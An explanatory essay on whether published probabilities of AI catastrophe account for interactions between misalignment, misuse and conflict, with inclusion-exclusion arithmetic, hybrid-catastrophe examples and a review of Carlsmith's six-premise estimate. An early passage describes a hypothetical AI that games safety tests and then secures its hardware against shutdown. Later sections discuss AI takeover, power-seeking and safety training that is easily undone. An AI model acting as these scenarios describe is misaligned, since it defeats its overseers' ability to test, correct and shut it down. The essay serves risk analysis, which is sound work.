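# Do published probabilities of AI catastrophe account for interactions between misalignment, misuse and conflict?

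## What it means for an estimate to include interactions between routes

Researchers and forecasters have published many estimates of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, usually quoted as bare percentages. These estimates come from arguments that multiply the probabilities of a chain of premises, surveys of experts, forecasting tournaments (in which participants put numbers on precisely worded questions), and the judgement of individual researchers. Most of the people who produce them agree that AI could lead to catastrophe in more than one way. Whether an estimate accounts for how those ways affect one another depends on what it measures.

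Studies define "catastrophe" differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets it at roughly a tenth of the world's population. Both reserve "existential" for something worse. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though the exact wording differs between studies.

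### Three routes and a mixed case

A route is a way in which AI could lead to catastrophe. Three of them dominate the literature.

Misalignment means that AI systems pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a fictional example. A company trains a system that learns to pass every safety test while still aiming to preserve itself. The company releases it, and so many people come to rely on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive. The system then secures its hardware against shutdown and begins to pursue aims that people would have stopped it from pursuing earlier.

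Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause great harm, as when a terrorist group uses a model to help design a pathogen and then releases it. The AI need not malfunction. It may be following its user's instructions accurately, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out.

Conflict means war, or a dangerous contest between states or other groups, that AI makes more likely or worse. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) gives the example of a state that uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system serving both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim may respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026) describes war games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash would escalate to nuclear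 use. The OECD classes the episode as a hazard, a plausible source of future harm, because it had no consequences outside the simulation.

Some catastrophes would not fit neatly into any of these descriptions. Suppose an AI agent that manages a country's communications pursues an aim its operators never gave it and shuts down part of the network. Normally, engineers would isolate the agent and the country would recover. But if this happened while two nuclear-armed states were on alert, the leaders of one might mistake the outage for the start of an attack. Neither the outage nor the crisis would have led to catastrophe on its own. A hybrid catastrophe is one that requires failures from two or more routes, none of which would have been enough alone.

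A roughly similar near miss occurred in September 1983, without modern AI. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes how a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight passing through clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not report an attack because he doubted that the United States would launch only five missiles and knew that the system was new. The fault was minor, but a less sceptical officer's response could have made it dangerous. Interpreting the event correctly also mattered in a more recent exercise, RAND's *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need in shaping the international response.

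### The probability of at least one catastrophe

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, or between 0% and 100%, that expresses how likely an event is. Nobody can count past AI catastrophes to find their frequency, so the probabilities at issue here are degrees of belief. A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the supposition that another happens. Write M for a catastrophe through misalignment, U for one through misuse and C for one through conflict. Then P(C | M), read "the probability of C given M", equals P(M and C) divided by P(M). Turned round, the same relation gives the chance of both:

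P(M and C) = P(M) × P(C | M)

Two events are independent when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. In that case, P(C | M) equals P(C), and the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities.

A total risk is the probability that at least one of the events happens. Adding the separate probabilities overshoots, because a future that contains two of the events enters the sum twice. The inclusion-exclusion formula removes the surplus. For three routes it runs:

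P(M or U or C) = P(M) + P(U) + P(C) − P(M and U) − P(M and C) − P(U and C) + P(M and U and C)

The last term adds back the probability that all three events happen, because the first three terms count it three times and the next three subtract it three times. Whatever the correlations are, the total cannot exceed the sum of the three probabilities or fall below the largest of them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) relies on the total normally being higher than the largest probability when it argues that several independent catastrophic risks raise the chance that AI development ends in catastrophe. How much higher the total is depends on the joint terms, and an author who publishes only three separate percentages has not supplied them.

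### Four things that go by the name of interaction

Grey and Segerie write that the categories of AI risk "overlap and amplify each other in practice". Overlap and amplification are two different claims, and writers on AI risk use "interaction" for at least two more.

Overlap is the double counting that the formula corrects, and it implies nothing about causes. If M has a probability of 5% and C of 3%, and the two are independent, both occur in 0.15% of futures and the total is 7.85%, slightly below the plain sum of 8%. The correction needed is larger when two labels cover the same event. For example, a state that releases an AI-designed pathogen in wartime has committed misuse and waged war. If two analysts each arrive at 5% by thinking only of that scenario, one under each heading, the independence formula turns a 5% risk into 9.75%. The same problem arises with drug mixtures. Roell, Reif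 and Motsinger-Reif (2017), in *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*, report that critics of the independence formula test it on a "sham mixture", a drug combined with itself, and that it fails.

A common cause is a condition that makes several routes more likely at once. The arrival of very capable AI is the obvious candidate. Suppose it has a 50% chance of arriving in the period, and neither M nor C can happen without it. If it arrives, M has a probability of 10% and C has a probability of 6%, independently of each other. The overall probabilities are still 5% for M and 3% for C, but both now occur in 0.3% of futures, twice as many as before, and the total drops to 7.7%. Neither route affects the other. The total drops because the two catastrophes coincide more often, which leaves more futures with neither.

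Events on one route can also causally change the chance of another. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that AI-enabled cyberattacks could make war more likely. Reducing one risk may also increase another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some influential alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier. Causal influence and a common cause can look identical in a table of probabilities, since both make P(C | M) differ from P(C). An intervention can distinguish them. Stopping the cyberattacks lowers the risk of war if the attacks were helping to cause it, but not if a third factor was driving both. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction between harm that propagates from one domain to another and failures that merely share a cause.

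The essay *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes a disaster that occurs if conditions C1 and C2 both hold, or if condition C3 holds. A single-route catastrophe is like C3, which is sufficient by itself, while a hybrid catastrophe needs two conditions together, like C1 and C2. If M, U and C stand for catastrophes that one route produces unaided, they exclude hybrids. Adjusting the correlations among M, U and C won't add hybrids to the estimate, so it needs a separate term for them.

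In *Understanding interactions between risk factors*, Diaz-Gallo, Brynedal and colleagues (2021) simulated populations of a million people, a thousand times for each causal scenario. When either of two processes was enough to cause a disease, and the disease was rare, the extra risks from two risk factors roughly added up. When the disease required both processes, the relative risks multiplied. So if one factor triples the risk and another doubles it, a person with both has about four times the risk of someone with neither in the first scenario, and about six times in the second. These multiples do not carry over to AI, but the way risks combine still depends on whether either process is enough to cause a catastrophe or both are required.

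### All-in and stand-alone probabilities

An estimate such as "the risk from misalignment is 5%" may be an all-in route probability, which is the chance that the route leads to catastrophe in the actual world, where the other routes are also present. It may instead be a stand-alone route probability, which is the chance that the route would lead to catastrophe if the other routes were absent.

Medical statisticians have long had names for this pair of estimates, because patients can die of more than one thing. Kalager, Adami and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer outcomes research*, use the example of the proportion of women who will be diagnosed with breast cancer before the age of 75. The crude figure is the real-world proportion, which allows for some women dying of something else first. The net figure is the hypothetical proportion if nobody could die of anything else before 75. Kalager and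 colleagues recommend the crude figure for planning health services and the net figure for comparing populations. *Statistical Modeling of HIV, Tuberculosis, and Hepatitis B Transmission in Ghana* adds an intermediate figure, the partial crude probability, which is the chance of death from one cause after some other cause has been eliminated. A policymaker who asks how much danger would remain if researchers solved alignment and nothing else changed wants something close to this intermediate figure.

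The hypothetical is harder to specify for AI than for cancer. A world without dangerous rivalry between states might also develop AI more slowly and test it more carefully, so removing the conflict route could also reduce the risk from misalignment. An analyst who gives a stand-alone figure has to say what else the hypothetical removes.

What a total leaves out depends on which of the two kinds of figure an author has given. Suppose first that 5% and 3% are all-in, so that each already includes any increase caused by the other route. The total then depends only on how much the two risks overlap. Vakil and Trappe (2019), in *Drug Combinations*, give a formula for this, which the statistician Bliss devised for pairs of drugs. The combined effect is a + b(1 − a)(1 − r), where a is the larger effect, b is the smaller, and r is the correlation between susceptibility to one and susceptibility to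 the other. With the all-in figures fixed, positive correlation lowers the total, from 7.85% at r = 0 to about 6.4% at r = 0.5 and 5% at r = 1, where the less likely catastrophe happens only in futures where the more likely one also happens.

Now suppose the same 5% and 3% are stand-alone probabilities, and that misaligned systems, even where they cause no catastrophe themselves, unsettle relations between states enough to raise the conflict risk from 3% to 5%. If there is no further dependence, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%, compared with 7.85% if the routes were independent. The interaction term is the total probability minus what independent routes with the same stand-alone probabilities would give, which here is +1.9 percentage points. If misaligned systems instead lowered the conflict risk from 3% to 2%, the total would be 6.9% and the interaction term −0.95 points. Roell and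 colleagues describe the same comparison in pharmacology, where a combined effect above the result of the independence formula counts as synergy and one below it as antagonism.

A reader who knows only that the routes are "positively correlated" therefore cannot tell which way to correct a published total. The total is too high if the author added all-in components, but probably too low if the components were stand-alone and one route makes another more likely.

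Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses are simpler to combine than probabilities. Expected losses in several domains add up to the expected total loss even if the domains are not independent, provided that no loss is counted twice. But the estimate for each domain must include the effects of its interactions with the others, and adding losses estimated in isolation leaves those effects out. Sienicki and Sienicki describe their own pathways as "neither mutually exclusive nor assumed independent" and decline to combine them into a number.

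### A worked example

In an illustrative case, misalignment alone carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and conflict alone carries a 3% risk over the same period. If the two routes are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215, which leaves a 7.85% chance of catastrophe.

Next comes the mixed case. Set aside the futures in which either route has produced a catastrophe by itself. Let a containable AI failure occur in 20% of futures and a major military crisis in 15%. If these two are independent, they coincide in 3% of futures. Let 30% of the coincidences end in catastrophe. The hybrid term is then 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points, and the total rises to 8.75%. (If the 20% and the 15% are shares of only those futures that escape a single-route catastrophe, the term is 0.83 points.)

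The failure and the crisis may well not be independent. For example, armed forces under threat may rush AI systems into service. If the two coincide twice as often, in 6% of futures, the hybrid term doubles to 1.8 percentage points and the total becomes 9.65%.

An analyst who assumes that AI failures and military crises are independent must still add the hybrid term's 0.9 points, since the two will sometimes coincide by chance. The term is six times the overlap correction of 0.15 points because contained failures and survivable crises are much more common than catastrophes. Positive correlation enlarges both corrections, but the overlap correction lowers the total while the hybrid term raises it. If a common cause doubled the probability that full catastrophes coincide and the probability that their milder precursors do, the first change would take 0.15 points off the total and the second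 would add 0.9.

The 30% is the least well-supported figure in this calculation. If it were 3%, the hybrid term would fall to 0.09 percentage points, small enough to ignore. Petrov's decision shows that a false alarm can come close to disaster and still do no harm, but one near miss is too little evidence to choose between 30% and 3%.

The attribution rule in a survey or forecasting question determines which cause a catastrophe is credited to, including when the catastrophe is a hybrid. In the independent version of the example, the true total is 8.75%. Changing only the attribution rule changes the published components and their sum as follows.

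| Hybrid credited to | Misalignment | Conflict | Plain sum | Error against 8.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes | 5.9% | 3.9% | 9.8% | 1.05 points too high |
| Misalignment only | 5.9% | 3.0% | 8.9% | 0.15 points too high |
| Neither route | 5.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 0.75 points too low |

A stricter rule would assign each catastrophe to only one route, such as whichever came first. The components would then add up exactly to the total, but readers could no longer tell from the conflict figure how many of those catastrophes would not have started without an AI failure.

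### Three questions to put to an estimate

1. What event did the question name? Extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity and permanent disempowerment are different events with different probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the last of these could come about gradually, with no acute disaster, so a question about extinction would miss it. It also matters whether the question covered one route or asked for a single total, one probability for catastrophe by any route. A single total includes every interaction by definition, hybrids among them. Whether the person answering had any of them in mind is something the number cannot reveal.

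2. What did the estimate hold fixed? A figure may assume that the other routes are absent, that no great war intervenes, or that every earlier premise in an argument has come true. Each assumption shuts out some interactions and may let in others. An estimate of misalignment risk that supposes a peaceful world has left out the communications failure in the middle of a nuclear alert, however carefully its author reasoned about everything else.

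3. How would a mixed case be counted? If an AI failure tips a crisis into nuclear war, the answer might go under misalignment, under conflict, under both or under neither. Where the wording leaves this open, two respondents who hold identical beliefs about the future can return different numbers for the same route.

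## Arguments about how misalignment, misuse and conflict affect one another

Most work on how misalignment, misuse and conflict affect one another is philosophical and strategic argument. It gives reasons to expect one danger to increase or reduce another, usually without an estimate of how much.

### The many-risks argument

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country serves its own interests by hurrying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Part of their case is a count of the ways things could go wrong. They call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable moral harm, and they list five that they consider credible and independent:

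- Misaligned AGI takes over.
- A person or group uses aligned AGI to dominate the world.
- A state goes to war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Successive AI-driven disruptions wear down social systems until they collapse.
- People gradually hand power to AI under competitive pressure, even though each system does what its user intends.

They argue that several such risks together make a catastrophe more likely than a single one would, and that solving alignment removes only the risk of takeover by misaligned AGI. Each danger can also return after it has been averted. The first AGI may be safe but a more powerful successor misaligned, and institutions that prevent misuse for years may later fail.

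The argument does not require the risks to be "independent" in the statistical sense. A second risk raises the total probability of catastrophe if it would cause one in some futures where the first would not. Suppose each of the five risks has a probability of 2%. The total is 9.6% if they are statistically independent, 10% if no two ever occur together, and 2% only if all five occur in exactly the same futures.

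Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word in another sense. They write that the five hypotheses "rest on substantively different assumptions", so that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. This claim is about arguments, and it is useful against a sceptic, because someone who is sure that AI will never seek power still has to consider preventive war. It does not justify combining the risks with the independence formula, because two dangers can rest on different assumptions and still tend to occur together.

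Even the claim about assumptions is too strong for the misuse and preventive-war hypotheses. The misuse hypothesis assumes that AGI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and the preventive-war hypothesis assumes that states believe it does. Good evidence against such an advantage would weaken both hypotheses, although states that mistakenly believed in it could still start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later question whether AGI would give this advantage, partly because rivals could steal a leading model.

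They acknowledge in a footnote that all five hypotheses also presuppose large increases in AI capability. They assume these increases because advocates of racing do too, but a reader who doubts that AGI is coming has to lower the probability of all five. They add in the same footnote that some of the risks may be negatively correlated, since learning that a takeover by misaligned AGI is unrealistic may make catastrophic misuse more likely. This would not weaken the argument, because if the probability of each risk is held fixed, negative correlation raises the probability that at least one of them occurs.

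### When alignment helps the wrong people

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that anyone who hopes to set up a dictatorship with AGI needs a system that will reliably carry out the plan, which a misaligned system would not do. Taken strictly, this creates a dilemma, because failed alignment risks an AI takeover and successful alignment risks misuse.

They think the strict version is wrong because alignment comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power but too unreliable for a would-be dictator to depend on. Another might be controllable enough for one disastrous act of misuse but still liable to take over later. It also matters whose goals the system serves, since an AI aligned with everyone whose interests count would leave nobody outside the group to victimise. Static alignment means matching users' goals as they are today,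 while dynamic alignment means keeping up as those goals change. Dynamic alignment protects better against takeover, but it also allows longer and more elaborate misuse.

Whether a trade-off exists therefore depends on the techniques that developers use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, and constitutional AI uses a model's ratings instead. Representation engineering alters a model's internal activations, which can make the model more honest but can also make it less honest. A small amount of further training can undo a model's safety training. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

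Who can exploit this depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can send it prompts can try to bypass its safety training, but retraining it requires special access. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders get only if the developer publishes them or someone steals them.

This is good evidence that alignment tools have harmful uses, but much weaker evidence about how much they affect catastrophic risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that failing to prevent misuse is different from making it easier. They cite two studies in which access to a language model made no significant difference to the viability of biological attack plans, and later company reports that did find models useful. They also note that a highly autonomous AGI that aimed to resist misuse would probably succeed in most cases. They conclude that some influential techniques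 probably raise the chance of a misuse catastrophe, but call the matter "necessarily speculative".

Their basic comparison is also generous, because it compares an aligned system with one that has had no alignment training and would be of little use to anybody. Developers more often choose between two ways of training a useful system. The effect on misuse then depends on whether the better method mainly makes the system more obedient or mainly makes it better at refusing harmful requests.

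If the trade-off is real, a table of separate risks can mislead policymakers about how much solving alignment would reduce the total. Suppose alignment has an even chance of success. If it fails, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe through misalignment and none through misuse. If it succeeds, there is a 6% chance of catastrophe through misuse and none through misalignment. The published risks would be 5% for misalignment and 3% for misuse, for a total of 8%. Solving alignment would leave a risk of 6%, not the 3% listed for misuse, because the 3% also averages in the half of cases where alignment fails and misuse poses no risk.

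Other links between misuse and misalignment make the two risks rise together. Grey and Segerie note that misuse can enable misalignment, as when a saboteur tampers with training data and the resulting system has aims its developer did not choose. Publishing a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, makes both misuse and misaligned deployment harder to prevent. But it also helps independent safety researchers and keeps control of AI from concentrating in a few hands, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave its overall effect open.

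### Racing and safeguards

Many social measures seem to avoid the trade-off between takeover and misuse, because they lower the risk of one without raising the risk of the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call such measures "uniform improvements", and one of their main candidates is slowing the race between firms or states.

*Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain how racing weakens safeguards. In this model, a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI stays below the level of capability that the developer can handle safely. Safety research raises that level, while other AI research pushes capability towards it. When tests show that capability is about to exceed the level, the developer has to stop. If competition keeps it from stopping, it gains little from the tests. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If a race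 doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Legislation and diplomacy suffer too, because they cannot speed up to match.

The same race could make war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the race would speed up military automation, leaving less time for decisions in a crisis. A weaker nuclear state might automate its launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments also cannot count AI the way they count missiles, so two sides might go to war because each expects to win.

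Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's hidden submarines and make a disarming first strike possible. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat such a search. Rendall and colleagues answer that the fear, even if unfounded, could make a government quick to fire.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the premises of those who want to race. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then a race increases the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI, and undermines liberal democracy. The four works discussed so far on racing and the trade-off agree closely, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum contributed to three of them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than four independent judgements would be.

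A race can thus cause both misalignment and war. It is also part of the conflict route already, because it is a dangerous contest between states. If a rushed developer loses control of its AI and no war follows, most people would call the result a misalignment catastrophe, even though rivalry between states helped cause it.

AGI might also promote peace. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could relieve scarcity, help monitor arms-control agreements, reduce misperception and allow states to make binding commitments. Most of these benefits require an AGI that governments can trust, so they would be lost if alignment failed.

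Conflict could also occur instead of a misalignment catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states losing an AI race to consider sabotage or missile strikes against a rival's data centres, and think either could halt development at a site almost immediately. Such an attack might start a war while delaying a takeover by the AI system being built there.

There is little direct evidence on whether racing makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where each repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an Unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending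 on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

The experiment did not confirm its preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The finding about rivalry came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In the two fullest statistical models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, with the other terms at their baseline values. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two models.

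These results support the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals. They cannot show that racing causes it, because every participant was in a race and there was no comparison group. Also, only the player who took the risk suffered the setback. A developer whose AI could harm everyone would suffer only part of the harm, so it might be less careful than the players were.

### Crises that weaken the response

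One danger may also leave the world less able to deal with the next. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, builds a general account of existential risk on this possibility. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, which the paper treats as the conventional view, in which an abrupt, large-scale event caused by superintelligent AI brings about extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

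Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and economic upheaval have already damaged institutions and public trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hinders repairs, and AI systems in health care and communications begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

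In this scenario, the attack is misuse and the wars are conflict, but neither would have been fatal to a healthy society. A forecaster could easily miss this hybrid catastrophe, because someone who asks separately whether a cyberattack or a regional war could end civilisation may reasonably answer "almost certainly not" to both. *Against racing to AGI* covers such hybrids by including accumulative collapse as a separate risk in its list of five. But a forecaster using that list may count some AI-triggered wars twice, once under accumulative collapse and once under preventive war or another heading.

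Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The pandemic shows how fast a local crisis can become global, but it is poor evidence for irreversible collapse, since the world's economies and governments survived it. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis. Until someone runs them, the scenario shows that such a collapse is possible but not how likely it is.

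A crisis does not always make the next one worse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that some interactions allow institutions to absorb or contain a disruption. For example, a government that survives a cyberattack may repair the weakness the attackers used.

### Accounting without independence

Sienicki and Sienicki provide a formula that keeps all these cases in view without first settling how the routes are correlated. Let K be a specified AI-mediated catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation. Let E be an existential outcome, which for them means human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Then:

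P(E) = P(K) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not K)

Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three existential outcomes if K happens. Survival alone is not enough, because the survivors might never be able to rebuild or govern themselves. The last term covers existential outcomes in futures where K never happens, such as gradual disempowerment. If P(K) is 8%, Q is 75% and the last term is 1%, the total is 3%. (These numbers are only illustrative. Sienicki and Sienicki assign no values to the terms.)

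The formula does not require the routes to be independent, because K either happens or does not. A war that begins with an AI-enabled cyberattack counts once in P(K), whichever route it is attributed to. Interactions can still change the total through P(K) or Q. An attack that makes war more likely can raise P(K), while one that leaves hospitals and governments unable to cope with a war lowers Q. In the example, reducing Q from 75% to 50% raises the total from 3% to 5%, even though catastrophe is no more likely. An analyst who estimated Q from disasters that occurred one at a time would miss that increase.

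Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimating the chances of avoiding extinction, collapse and disempowerment separately, then multiplying them to get Q, would bring back an independence assumption. They also caution against judging a policy by Q alone. Suppose new safeguards cut P(K) from 10% to 4%, mainly by preventing disasters from which humanity would have recovered. Q might then fall from 90% to 80%, even though the existential risk through K has fallen from 1% to 0.8%.

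This division does not match Kasirzadeh's. The 2040 scenario develops slowly but ends in blackouts and wars, so it passes through K. A sudden AI takeover that left everyone alive but powerless might not pass through K, depending on how the analyst defined it.

### Proposed interactions by pair

In the table below, a positive sign means that more danger on one route increases the danger on the other, and a negative sign means that it reduces that danger.

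| Routes | Proposed mechanism | Sign | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and misuse | Methods that make AI controllable also help malicious users and designers | Negative | Moderate for the mechanism, weak for its effect on catastrophe |
| Misalignment and misuse | Misuse corrupts the training of AI systems | Positive | Weak: Grey and Segerie state it briefly |
| Misalignment and conflict | Racing leaves less time for safety work and makes it harder to stop | Positive | Moderate: detailed arguments and one exploratory experiment with no race-free comparison |
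| Misalignment and conflict | AGI that states can trust helps to keep the peace, and misaligned AGI does not | Positive | Weak: an inference from a list of possible benefits |
| Misalignment and conflict | Attacks on data centres delay dangerous AI | Negative | Weak: an inference from what states might do in a race |
| Misuse and conflict | Cyberattacks and disinformation provoke wars or hinder the response to them | Positive | Weak to moderate: plausible mechanisms and a thought experiment |

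## Estimates made by multiplying premises

One way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened is to list the events that would all have to occur. The analyst estimates each event on the supposition that the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies the results. For three events A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This formula is exact even when the events are not independent. But the analyst has to estimate the conditional probabilities accurately, and the product covers only futures in which every listed event occurs.

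### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but other researchers have reviewed, simulated and adapted the method.

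Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. The argument concerns AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

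Each estimate in the table below is conditional on all the premises above it being true. The last two columns are calculated from the estimates.

| Premise | Estimate | Chance that the chain holds this far | Chance that it breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
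| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith doubts premise 2 mostly because collections of specialised systems might do the same work without planning or strategic awareness. On premise 3, Carlsmith expects full control over an AI system's aims to be very difficult, but thinks developers might still build systems that behave well in the situations those systems actually encounter. The estimate for premise 4 allows for smaller failures that would warn people in time. Premise 5 is a large further step, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from disempowering everyone.

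Even for power-seeking AI, the product is a lower bound. A dangerous system that didn't look attractive to deploy might still escape during testing, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Low and high estimates for each premise gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to above 10%. The note announcing this gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which estimates changed.

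### Misuse in the futures that count as safe

Each premise depends on the ones before it, but they are all steps toward a catastrophe caused by misalignment. In a footnote, Carlsmith excludes misalignment that does not involve seeking power, and also excludes cases where AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways".

According to the table, in 31.2% of futures people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so, and safe ones are not much harder to build than dangerous ones. Premise 3 is false in these futures, so they don't count toward Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe. But they are the futures in which a would-be dictator is most likely to get a powerful system that reliably follows orders. If misuse led to catastrophe in a tenth of them, it would add about 3 percentage points to the total risk from AI and leave Carlsmith's 5% unchanged.

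In another 8.1% of futures, an AI failure causes trillion-dollar damage but does not disempower humanity. Such a failure could become a hybrid catastrophe if it happened during a nuclear alert and set off a war. Civilisation might then collapse even though no AI system had gained lasting power. Premise 5 would be false in that case, so the multiplied estimate would exclude the collapse.

An anonymous academic computer scientist, one of the reviewers Open Philanthropy invited to comment, made a similar criticism, that the framing neglected correlations between misuse and misalignment catastrophes. The reviewer also suggested that misuse might provide the warnings that lead people to correct AI systems. In that case, some misuse would make a misalignment catastrophe less likely, so the correlation would be partly negative.

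### Where conflict enters the estimates

None of the six premises is about war or rivalry between states, but both could affect most of them.

Carlsmith bases his 80% for premise 2 mainly on which abilities make an AI system useful. A state that feared falling behind a rival would have a further incentive to build APS systems, so a reader who expects intense rivalry might assign a higher probability.

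Carlsmith explicitly considers competition in premises 3 and 4. On premise 3, Carlsmith thinks rivalry could make developers willing to release a system they know may be misaligned, and that in a military conflict some might knowingly risk their own death or permanent disempowerment. On premise 4, Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to use risky systems first and others to follow to avoid being left behind.

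Premise 5 depends on whether people manage to correct the failures, and conflict could hinder them. Safer systems may cost more or perform worse, which puts cautious states and firms at a disadvantage unless they can coordinate with the rest. Misaligned systems might spread mistrust between groups, or help terrorists and dictators. In open fighting, they could be hard to deter with threats of retaliation if they had no territory to strike and kept backup copies of themselves, and biological weapons would not harm them.

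All this affects the 5% estimate only through averages. Suppose that 40% of the futures satisfying the first three premises contain an intense race between states, and that premise 4 has an 80% chance of being true in those futures and 55% in the others. The average is 65%, which matches Carlsmith's figure, but someone who had never considered a race might also have settled on 65%.

The example also shows why good conditioning is hard. Trillion-dollar failures are more common in the futures with a race, so if one occurs, the chance that a race is under way rises from 40% to 49%. An estimate for premise 5 should account for this higher chance of a race.

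Carlsmith's figure is meant to be an all-in probability, so it should include both the ways conflict makes a takeover easier and the ways conflict could prevent one, such as a war that destroys chip factories and delays APS systems past 2070. Carlsmith bases the 65% for premise 1 on a forecast of AI progress that his report does not discuss, so readers cannot check whether it allows for such a war.

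The estimate covers some catastrophes with mixed causes but not others. If war between states keeps people from stopping misaligned systems that then take over, all six premises are true and the catastrophe counts. If an AI failure provokes a war and the war does the lasting damage, the catastrophe does not count.

### The reviewers' estimates

Twelve of the invited reviews are public. The reviewers' overall probabilities of catastrophe by 2070 range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The median is a little under 3%. Seven reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's original 5%, and five gave estimates above it.

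The reviewers disagreed on almost every premise. Their estimates run from 10% to over 99% for premise 1, from 0.1% to 80% for premise 3, and from under 1% to 95% for premise 5. They agreed more on premise 6, where nine of the ten who gave a figure chose between 50% and 98%. The tenth may have misread the premise. The lowest overall estimate came from a reviewer who gave premise 3 a 0.1% chance and premise 5 a 0.5% chance, which multiply to five in a million before counting the other premises.

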